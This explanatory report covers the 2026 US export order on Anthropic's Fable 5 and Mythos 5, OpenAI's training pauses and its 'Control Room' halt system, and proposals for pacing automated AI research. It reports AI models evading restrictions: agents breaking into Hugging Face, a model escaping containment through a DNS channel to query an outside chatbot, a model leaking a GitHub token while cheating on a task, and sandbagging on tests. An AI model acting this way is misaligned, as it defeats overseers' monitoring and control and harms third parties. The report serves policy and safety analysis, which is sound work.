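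Anthropic said in April that it would first develop safeguards on a less dangerous model and then offer models of the Mythos class more widely. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it launched Fable 5 for the general public, with classifiers, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted organizations. On October 6 it expanded its verification program for security professionals to three tiers, and security teams can now apply for the level of access that suits their work. Glasswing members move into a tier called Specialized Access. Applications are fairer to small firms than a list of hand-picked partners, though Anthropic still sets the criteria. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind.

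OpenAI has a comparable program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In August, while the company was tightening its own security, researchers reported losing their access through the program, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). The evidence is thin, but anyone whose defense depends on vetted access risks losing that access. The developer is most likely to withdraw a model when it has just become worried about attacks, which may be when defenders need it.

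### The order of June 12

The US Commerce Department intervened three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to press reports summarized in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers knew a way around the models' safeguards. This method would supposedly let a user access the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

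Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to inform one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly, mostly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, about particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters. They work quickly because it does not have to write a general rule first.

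This letter was far broader. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included foreign nationals inside the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their country. The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because, by its account, it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. An email address, payment card or internet address doesn't reveal a customer's nationality. A business customer may have hundreds of employees using one API key, or may have built the model into a product with its own users. Anthropic's other models stayed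 available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Access therefore returned first for the model with fewer safeguards, which is odd if the government was worried about a flaw in the safeguards, but makes sense if it had come to rely on knowing who the users were. In the two weeks between the letters, the defenders for whom Anthropic had built its vetted program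 had also lost access to Mythos 5.

Another developer announced a staged release on the same day. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company offered its new models first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process under a June 2 executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had said it chose its partners itself.

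Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30 in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

### Who was right about the jailbreak?

Commerce gave few reasons in public. Its best argument comes from Anthropic's April announcement, which warned that abilities like those of Mythos Preview could do severe damage if misused. Fable 5 belongs to the same class and anyone could sign up for it, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. If someone had found a broad way around the safeguards, foreign intelligence services could have used the model while the government went through a formal process. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the order's legal basis, accepts that the reported capabilities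 gave the government factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was broad. The letter contained no details, and the company had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a product, no frontier developer could release a new model.

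That argument is sound, if limited, because every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks. The example also shows how hard it is to decide which requests to block. Programmers routinely ask models to find and fix flaws in their code, so a classifier that blocked such requests would block one of the product's main uses.

The dispute is whether the technique unlocked capabilities particular to Mythos or only ones that GPT-5.5 also had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second answer, but the quick lifting of the restrictions fits it better. However, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, which leaves open whether something had changed since June 12.

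Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wants Congress to write into law a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Just Security argues that unless the administration accepts wider safety rules for AI, its only tool may be private letters to individual companies, which leave the rest of the industry guessing. Such letters also invite suspicion, and some observers wondered whether the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

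### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay in the data center and only text crosses the border. How much of the AI industry the US Commerce Department can control under its current powers depends on whether this counts as an export.

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. It consistently held that remote access is not an export as long as the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. Congress also had a bill before it, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access. Congress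 would hardly need to grant that power if the bureau already had it.

The June 12 letter treated access through an API as a "release" of controlled technology. It relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the export regulations let Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

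Neither legal ground fits the order easily. By law, "technology" means information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. A short-lived January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, but not to models as such, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, whereas the order barred foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

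The government's best reply is that a hosted model that writes working exploits gives a foreign intelligence service much of what it would get from stealing the weights. Remote software did nothing of the kind when the old opinions were written. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it is weaker support for the government's reading of the current law, especially since the bureau had read it the other way for so long.

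Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. After Commerce withdrew the letter, a court had much less to decide, but it remained unsettled whether Commerce could send another. On a broad reading, any company that sells AI services to foreign customers, or employs foreign engineers to run them, might need licenses. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control specifying which technical capabilities concern it. Developers would then at least know before a launch whether they needed a license.

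### Stopping a model inside the company

When a developer runs a model on its own research machines, no foreign customer is involved, and the developer can stop the model without asking anyone. OpenAI did so three times between July and October 2026, each time after a model did something the company had not anticipated.

| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | A model built for long tasks kept looking for ways around its restrictions | Staff access to that model |
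| July and August | Agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then two weeks of reinforcement learning |
| September 20 to October 1 | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools |

The July case was fairly mild. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to share its results only in Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed a benchmark's public instructions instead. OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then let staff use it again with restrictions.

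OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the rules for stopping a run that the company wrote after the Hugging Face break-in. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the inference compute that it monitors. The investigators can be fooled, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its goals, according to research mentioned in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

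Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its own safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI's new rules failed about a month later. On September 20, a model in training was working out who had written a blog post. It was not allowed to use the live internet, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), a report in the Beijing News, describes how the model encoded questions in address lookups and received answers from a public chatbot the same way. The model first tested the channel by asking for the capital of France.

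The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed. 罗 adds that the team was confused about whether to stop the run, which continued for another two and a half hours before someone ended it by hand.

In November OpenAI described a system meant to close this gap. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses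 if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh for every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research.

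On September 20, the run continued for about 168 minutes after the suspicious activity began: 15 before the alert, 3 more before the team acknowledged it, and roughly 150 after that. If the team had ordered a halt through Control Room as soon as it acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended within 19 minutes of the start of the activity. Detection would have taken 15 of those minutes, so eliminating the 35 seconds a halt takes would barely help. Faster detection would help more, as would letting the monitor stop a run without waiting for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops a job if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

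A fast halt therefore depends on more than the switch. The company needs a complete list of running jobs, and every job has to pass through a checkpoint that can refuse it. Someone must have clear authority to stop an expensive run on incomplete evidence. The company also has to rehearse, or it may discover during an emergency that the automatic shutdown doesn't work. Refusing requests whenever the control system fails is the safe design, but each fault then stops research, and engineers under deadline pressure will be tempted to bypass the system. Some bills would legally require companies to be able to shut down a model, and an inspector would have to test all of these things as well as the switch.

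Halting one job also does not make the next one safe, so OpenAI stopped a whole class of work in September. It had said that training would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the pause to October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to seal a program in), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a stricter approach, in which a developer would have to document the case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases of the kind used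 in aviation an aspiration for now.

Halting a model does not reverse what it has already done. Another internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Anyone could have copied the token before the job stopped, and the remedy was to cancel it. A program that an agent has started on somebody else's computer may also keep running after the agent stops. By mid-September OpenAI had found about 24 cases of agents behaving badly and had notified dozens of outside parties, according to 罗, and it expected the full review to take months. Training can also leave traces in a model, and OpenAI decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model that had used the DNS trick.

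A halt only helps if someone notices the problem. When OpenAI looked back after September 20, it found that its monitors had not properly flagged earlier attempts to reach outside services through DNS. The tool that should have detected unusual DNS traffic did not cover that training environment.

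## Deciding what counts as AI research, and who checks

An order to halt a model stops everything the model was doing, but most plans for slowing automated AI R&D would limit only the use of a developer's models or computing power to build better models. The developer could still serve customers, test models and fix software. These plans require someone to decide which jobs count as AI research, and someone outside the company to check that it classifies them honestly.

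### From filtering data to building a successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. His passage on this limit, reprinted in Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), describes a range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person taking part in or understanding the process. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may soon be able to, and that no company should let them.

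Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The definition is clear, but it would make a poor legal trigger because a company could avoid meeting it by having one person sign off on its AI agents' plans.

Amodei's proposed rule covers much more. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Read literally, this bars using the new model even to write data-filtering code, because better data makes a better model. Amodei calls such work mundane. Older models could still do this work. The rule removes the need to decide how much automation is too much, but someone still has to decide whether a given job improves future models.

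Researchers outside the companies have offered broader definitions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count any computing power that improves capabilities, even if the same work also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work it doesn't have to count.

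In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) require that restricting the work a definition covers would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies reframe their projects to escape it, and that experts would largely agree on how to classify a given job. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some work so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety and outsiders keep access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than exempt work that speeds up progress. They also ignore jobs that need little computing power. That makes sense for a limit on computing power but less sense for a waiting period, because a new model could suggest a better training method in one short conversation.

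California lawmakers have their own version in SB 27, a bill introduced in December. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), during the waiting period a developer could still train and evaluate a new model, sell access to it, and run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI R&D, or use its output to "materially improve" the architecture or training of frontier models. Lifland and colleagues consider this definition good but somewhat vague, and think it may need more detail before anyone can enforce it.

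### Six jobs under two definitions

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and uses it for five internal jobs, while a customer uses it for a sixth. Dean and Larsen's definition is meant for measuring computing power, and SB 27's is meant for restricting what a new model does, so a job sometimes fits one definition but not the other.

| Job | Does it count for Dean and Larsen? | Would SB 27's waiting period forbid it? |
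|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in the software that serves customers | No, unless the fix also helps research | Probably not, but the permitted uses don't clearly include it |
| Writing a kernel (low-level chip code) that speeds up training | Yes | Yes, if the improvement is "material" |
| Running an experiment on a new training method | Yes | Yes |
| Generating training data | Yes | Probably, if the data is for a successor; no, if it is for the model's own further training |
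| Testing a model for deception | Only if the results also help make models more capable | No |
| A customer's startup doing AI research | No, unless the developer trains on the results | No |

The bug is hard to classify because a developer may use the same software to serve customers and to run the millions of practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs. If so, a fix that makes the software faster also makes research cheaper.

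These practice attempts are also why the two definitions differ on training data. A model in reinforcement learning generates much of its own training material. Dean and Larsen count generating this material as capability work, while SB 27's waiting period allows it as part of training, although the bill's separate cap on computing power covers training too.

The test for deception produces the clearest disagreement. Suppose testers find that a model sometimes claims to have checked its code when it hasn't, and the developer trains it to stop. The model is now more honest and also a better programmer. The test is a permitted evaluation under SB 27, but Dean and Larsen would count it as capability work if it led to the improvement in programming.

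Neither definition counts the startup's research in itself. Lifland and colleagues worry that such research will reach the frontier developer. Dean and Larsen would count customer requests if the developer trained on the answers or on paraphrases of them. But a startup could use the model to discover a better training method and sell the idea to the developer, which would then benefit without training on any of the answers.

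Small changes in classification can matter a lot. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to capability R&D and 4% to other R&D. If the company relabeled one-sixteenth of its capability work as safety work, the reported share of other R&D would double to 8%, while the capability share would fall only to 60%.

### Acting only when a threshold is crossed

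IFP proposes a narrower target, the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. The government would identify these activities and set a threshold for each. Companies could carry on as before until they crossed one. They would then have incentives to move computing power and staff from that activity to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. IFP expects AI research could still advance much faster under this scheme than it does today.

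This approach could appeal to people who doubt that automated research will speed up much. If they are right, companies will never cross the thresholds and the policy will impose little burden. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds could produce a compromise between people who disagree about how far automation will go. But it has not settled which activities should be on the list, or whether they should qualify based on their speed or the kind of capability they develop.

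Thresholds based on speed would be hard to apply. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic were above or below a doubling depending on the method, so reasonable analysts could disagree about whether the company had crossed a threshold of doubled speed. A threshold based on logged events, such as agents starting large training runs that no person has approved, would be easier to check. But it would also be easier to evade, because an employee could approve every run without reading the plan.

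Companies could also cheat on tests of research ability by training a model to do badly on them, which is known as sandbagging. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, suggests that auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. Auditors could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

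Even an honest company might cross a threshold only shortly before the danger arrives. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to respond if capabilities keep growing exponentially. An activity threshold avoids a lot of unnecessary regulation, but only if someone is already measuring the activity and the government has already decided what to do when the threshold is crossed.

### Publishing safety research instead of judging its purpose

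Most proposals exempt or require safety research, which gives companies a reason to describe other work as safety research. Safety and capability work also often overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. A monitor that spots mistakes in an agent's reasoning can catch sabotage, but a developer can also use its scores to train a stronger agent. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two kinds of work. A regulator will also know much less than the company about how the company plans to use the results.

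The AI Futures Project's main answer is to require publication, so that auditors don't have to judge why a company did the research. A developer would have to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research, and publish the results and most of the code. It could still use this computing power to look for a better training method, but it would have to do the whole search itself and then publish the method for its competitors to use. It could also meet the requirement by donating the computing power to outside safety groups.

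The rules would develop gradually. The minimum might start at 5% of computing power, low enough that it would do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Some exceptions to publication would be approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors, who would have complete records of the work, would make sure any capability progress was still made public. If the arrangement produced useful safety research without too much capability progress, the minimum could rise to perhaps 25%.

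Requiring publication may discourage some of the most useful safety experiments, which involve a company's newest model and production code, because the company would have to reveal the details. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and is unsure how best to handle it. It also considers a competitive alternative, in which auditors would check that the work was for safety and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. This would better protect trade secrets but would require the difficult judgments that publication is meant to avoid.

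Publishing a capability advance also doesn't undo it. Competitors, including Chinese ones, could use the method too, and the company that found it might benefit most if it had more chips or could use the method before publication. The rule removes much of the incentive to disguise capability research as safety work, which is probably enough if the public research gets 5% of computing power. At 25%, that research could speed up the whole field, so auditors would have to monitor its results.

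The AI Futures Project suggests that during a waiting period, a company could use new models for safety research, but only within this published share. Auditors would then not have to distinguish safety work from capability work in the rest of the company. They would still have to decide whether a model's activity counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice.

### Evaluators inside the company

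The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

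Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee, and says the Accord advocated similar steps. Anthropic committed to the idea earlier in the autumn and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company to judge independently whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.

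An embedded evaluator could read code, follow internal discussions and ask an engineer what a large job is for. Being there all the time helps, because a company can prepare for an inspection that lasts a few weeks. But a company could put a sensitive project in a restricted group and truthfully say that its evaluators had the same access as most of its staff. The AI Futures Project therefore asks for auditors who act like privileged employees, with extensive access. It also expects companies to pressure outside risk assessors to find their models safe, and an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may find that pressure hard to resist.

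During its temporary assessment of Anthropic, METR learned enough from interviews and internal data to estimate how fast the models were improving, but that evidence would not be enough to classify thousands of research jobs. METR could also use evidence that Anthropic later redacted, so readers can't check how it affected the conclusions. A law could protect trade secrets by requiring that the full report go only to a regulator or a second evaluator, and that the public get the redacted version.

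A government evaluator would have more authority but might not be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House could influence the findings, it could go easy on a favored company or punish one it disliked. Amodei's proposal allows testing by government agencies, outside organizations they license, or both. Using both would make it harder for a single office to control the result.

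### What employees know

Employees can explain things that documents leave out, such as why a project changed its name or who asked for an experiment. SB 27 would require large developers to publish surveys in which staff report, among other things, how much AI speeds up their work. METR gave little weight to a similar survey at Anthropic. Evaluators would probably learn more from factual questions, such as which model wrote a piece of code or what a team did with the results of a safety experiment. A company could mislead evaluators by choosing which employees they interview, coaching those employees beforehand or keeping them away from sensitive work, so evaluators should choose the employees themselves and interview them in private.

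The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power, if the penalties for cheating are harsh. IFP also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers. Anthropic already publishes a policy for reporting violations of its safety framework and preventing retaliation against people who report them. However, an employee who reports to the company's own management has to trust that management.

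Whistleblowers are most useful when many people share a secret. Hiding a big training run has usually required the silence of many engineers, any of whom might talk. Automation weakens this protection. In OpenAI's research organization, agents already put in more workdays than people. If a few managers could run a large project with agents doing the rest, few people would know enough to report it, just when automated research became most worrying.

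### Reading the logs

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all their computing work in a database. For a research job, the entry would name its owner, the chips it used, and its code and data. It would also link to the agent that started the job and to any agents or jobs that it started in turn. An auditor who found a suspicious experiment could trace it back to the person or agent responsible. AI systems and people would classify the jobs together, with AI systems doing most of the work because people can't read the records of every job. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

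Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a share *f* of the computing power classified this way actually goes to capabilities, the chance that at least one mislabeled project is in the sample is 1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰. When *f* is 10%, the chance is 96%. When *f* is 2%, one disclosure has only a 45% chance of including a mislabeled project, but four disclosures, covering about two months, have a 91% chance. But the company writes the descriptions and could make a training experiment sound like a safety test. The sample is a much stronger check if the auditor can open the code and data behind each description.

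An AI that reads the logs depends on the labels and links that the company's software supplies, and a company that also provides the AI could tune it to overlook certain jobs. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log would show how many tokens each customer used but would omit the text of requests made under a promise of zero data retention. A developer could therefore hide research by having a friendly outside firm do it as an ordinary customer under such a promise. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data, and would have auditors check this.

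*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes between misleading auditors about the computing power they can see and doing forbidden work on computing power they can't see. Better classification helps only with the first problem. To detect hidden work, auditors need a complete inventory of the company's chips, including those it rents, and perhaps hardware checks to confirm what the chips are running. They also have to make sure the company isn't using another developer's model for research it isn't allowed to do with its own.

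Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all computing power, the error would be larger than the 4% that their example gives to non-capability R&D. Such an audit could show whether a company had cut its capability research by half, but it could not confirm that the company was using a promised 5% of its computing power for safety.

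Legal liability would give executives a reason to look for errors. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect chief executives and boards would then order more internal checks to avoid signing something false. That would help against an employee who hides work from management, but less against executives who want the work hidden and think no one will find it.

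## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

Under a waiting period, a developer may test and sell a new model as soon as training ends, but may not use it to improve later models until a set time has passed. In the meantime, people and older models continue the research. The aim comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's later description of the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons. A waiting period slows the automation loop by delaying when a finished model starts work on its successor.

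### From two weeks to nine months

Anthropic announced the shortest waiting period on November 30, 2026. Whenever it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also drop the wait.

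| Version | Length of the wait | Models that have to wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 days | Each model that advances the frontier | Voluntary experiment |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could increase it substantially | Models with significantly greater capabilities | Proposal, November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Perhaps nine months | All models | Proposal, August 2026 |

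The AI Futures Project also considers limiting the ability of the models used for research instead of their age. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) calls the age rule a "lag" and the ability rule a "freeze". A lag lets researchers use better models over time, some months behind the newest ones. Because a freeze holds ability at a fixed level, the AI Futures Project thinks one country acting alone could keep it only if that level were fairly high. A freeze also needs a reliable measure of ability, whereas a simple lag needs only a date.

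### When the wait starts, and for which models

Choosing that date is hard because developers train in stages and often keep adjusting a model after the first version is on sale. If the wait begins when a company declares training finished, the company could delay the declaration and use the model for research in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues explain that California's SB 27 would count from the last change to the weights, so a model whose weights had just changed would have to wait whether or not the company called it finished.

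This start date could discourage repairs. Suppose a developer discovers that its research model sometimes leaks passwords, and retrains it slightly to stop this. The repaired model has new weights, so the waiting period starts again. A 14-day wait would only be a nuisance, but if the wait were nine months, the developer would be tempted to leave the fault unfixed.

Exempting small updates would solve that problem, but companies could then avoid the waiting period by making many small updates. Amodei's law would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. If that meant at least 10% better than the previous model, a company could make eight successive improvements of 9% each and have a model about twice as good without ever waiting.

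A better test would compare each new model with the best one that is already old enough to use. One of the definitions in the post by elifland and romeo does this by allowing a company to use only AIs that are no more capable than those it trained a given number of months ago. Eight small improvements would then count as one large one, and a repaired model could be used again immediately if it was no more capable than before. But the rule would be less simple, because someone would have to measure capability.

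No start date based on weights covers better tools or extra inference, either of which can make an old model a much stronger researcher.

### What a new model may do during the wait

According to Parekh, Anthropic's 14-day rule allows a new model to do safety and security work. SB 27 would also allow this. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

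Security work shows why an exemption is useful. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, relying heavily on its models to find them. A developer that had to use nine-month-old models for this work would probably miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model could find.

Safety research is riskier to exempt from the waiting period, partly because it often improves capabilities as well. It could also involve a model that nobody yet understands in the development of its successor, which the wait is partly meant to prevent. For example, a model that writes its successor's safety tests could sabotage them. An exemption could therefore cover work such as searching the company's systems for flaws but exclude anything that affects how the next model is trained or tested.

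elifland and romeo distinguish waits that apply only inside the developer from "uniform" ones that apply to customers too. If the wait applied only inside the developer, a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for AI research on the first day, while the developer's own staff had to keep using a weaker one. A law could prevent this by forbidding all frontier developers to use any new model for AI R&D until its wait was over, while still letting everyone else use it.

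### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of model takes 12 units of research. The first model does 2 units a month, the second 4 and the third 8. Without a wait, each model starts researching its successor immediately. With a three-month wait, the previous model does the research for the first three months, at half the new model's speed.

The first model's successor takes 6 months without a wait. With a 3-month wait, the older model does 1 unit of work a month and completes 3 units before the wait ends. The new model then needs another 4.5 months for the remaining 9 units, so the successor takes 7.5 months in all.

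| Speed of the new model | Time to the next generation, no wait | Time with a three-month wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units a month | 6 months | 7.5 months | 25% |
| 4 units a month | 3 months | 4.5 months | 50% |
| 8 units a month | 1.5 months | 3 months | 100% |

The wait adds 1.5 months to each generation, which is a much larger share of the total when research is fast. By the third generation, the older model finishes all 12 units just as the wait ends, so the newest model does no research on its own successor. The three generations together take 15 months instead of 10.5. The wait reduces the acceleration, but each generation still takes less time than the one before.

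As long as the new model does some of the work, the time lost per generation is:

time lost = length of the wait × (1 − old model's speed ÷ new model's speed)

If the old model works half as fast as the new one, a three-month wait delays research by 1.5 months. If the old model were 90% as fast, the same wait would delay research by only 0.3 months, or about nine days. The delay therefore depends on how much models improve during the wait.

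The example leaves out a lot, including the time needed for training runs and the time researchers spend waiting for chips to run their experiments. If chips are the main constraint, a faster AI researcher speeds up research less, so making it wait also slows research less.

### How much time the rules might buy

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work. They define full automation of AI research roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

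Gould and Bostock ran the same model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

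The later milestones are delayed more because more generations of models have to go through the wait before those milestones are reached. According to Gould and Bostock, the delays are limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of results are close, but that is weak evidence that they are right, since both use the same model and most of the same assumptions.

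For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous assumptions. Amodei's version covers only significantly better models. A later start or an exemption for small updates would reduce the delay. The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the real effect could easily be much larger or smaller.

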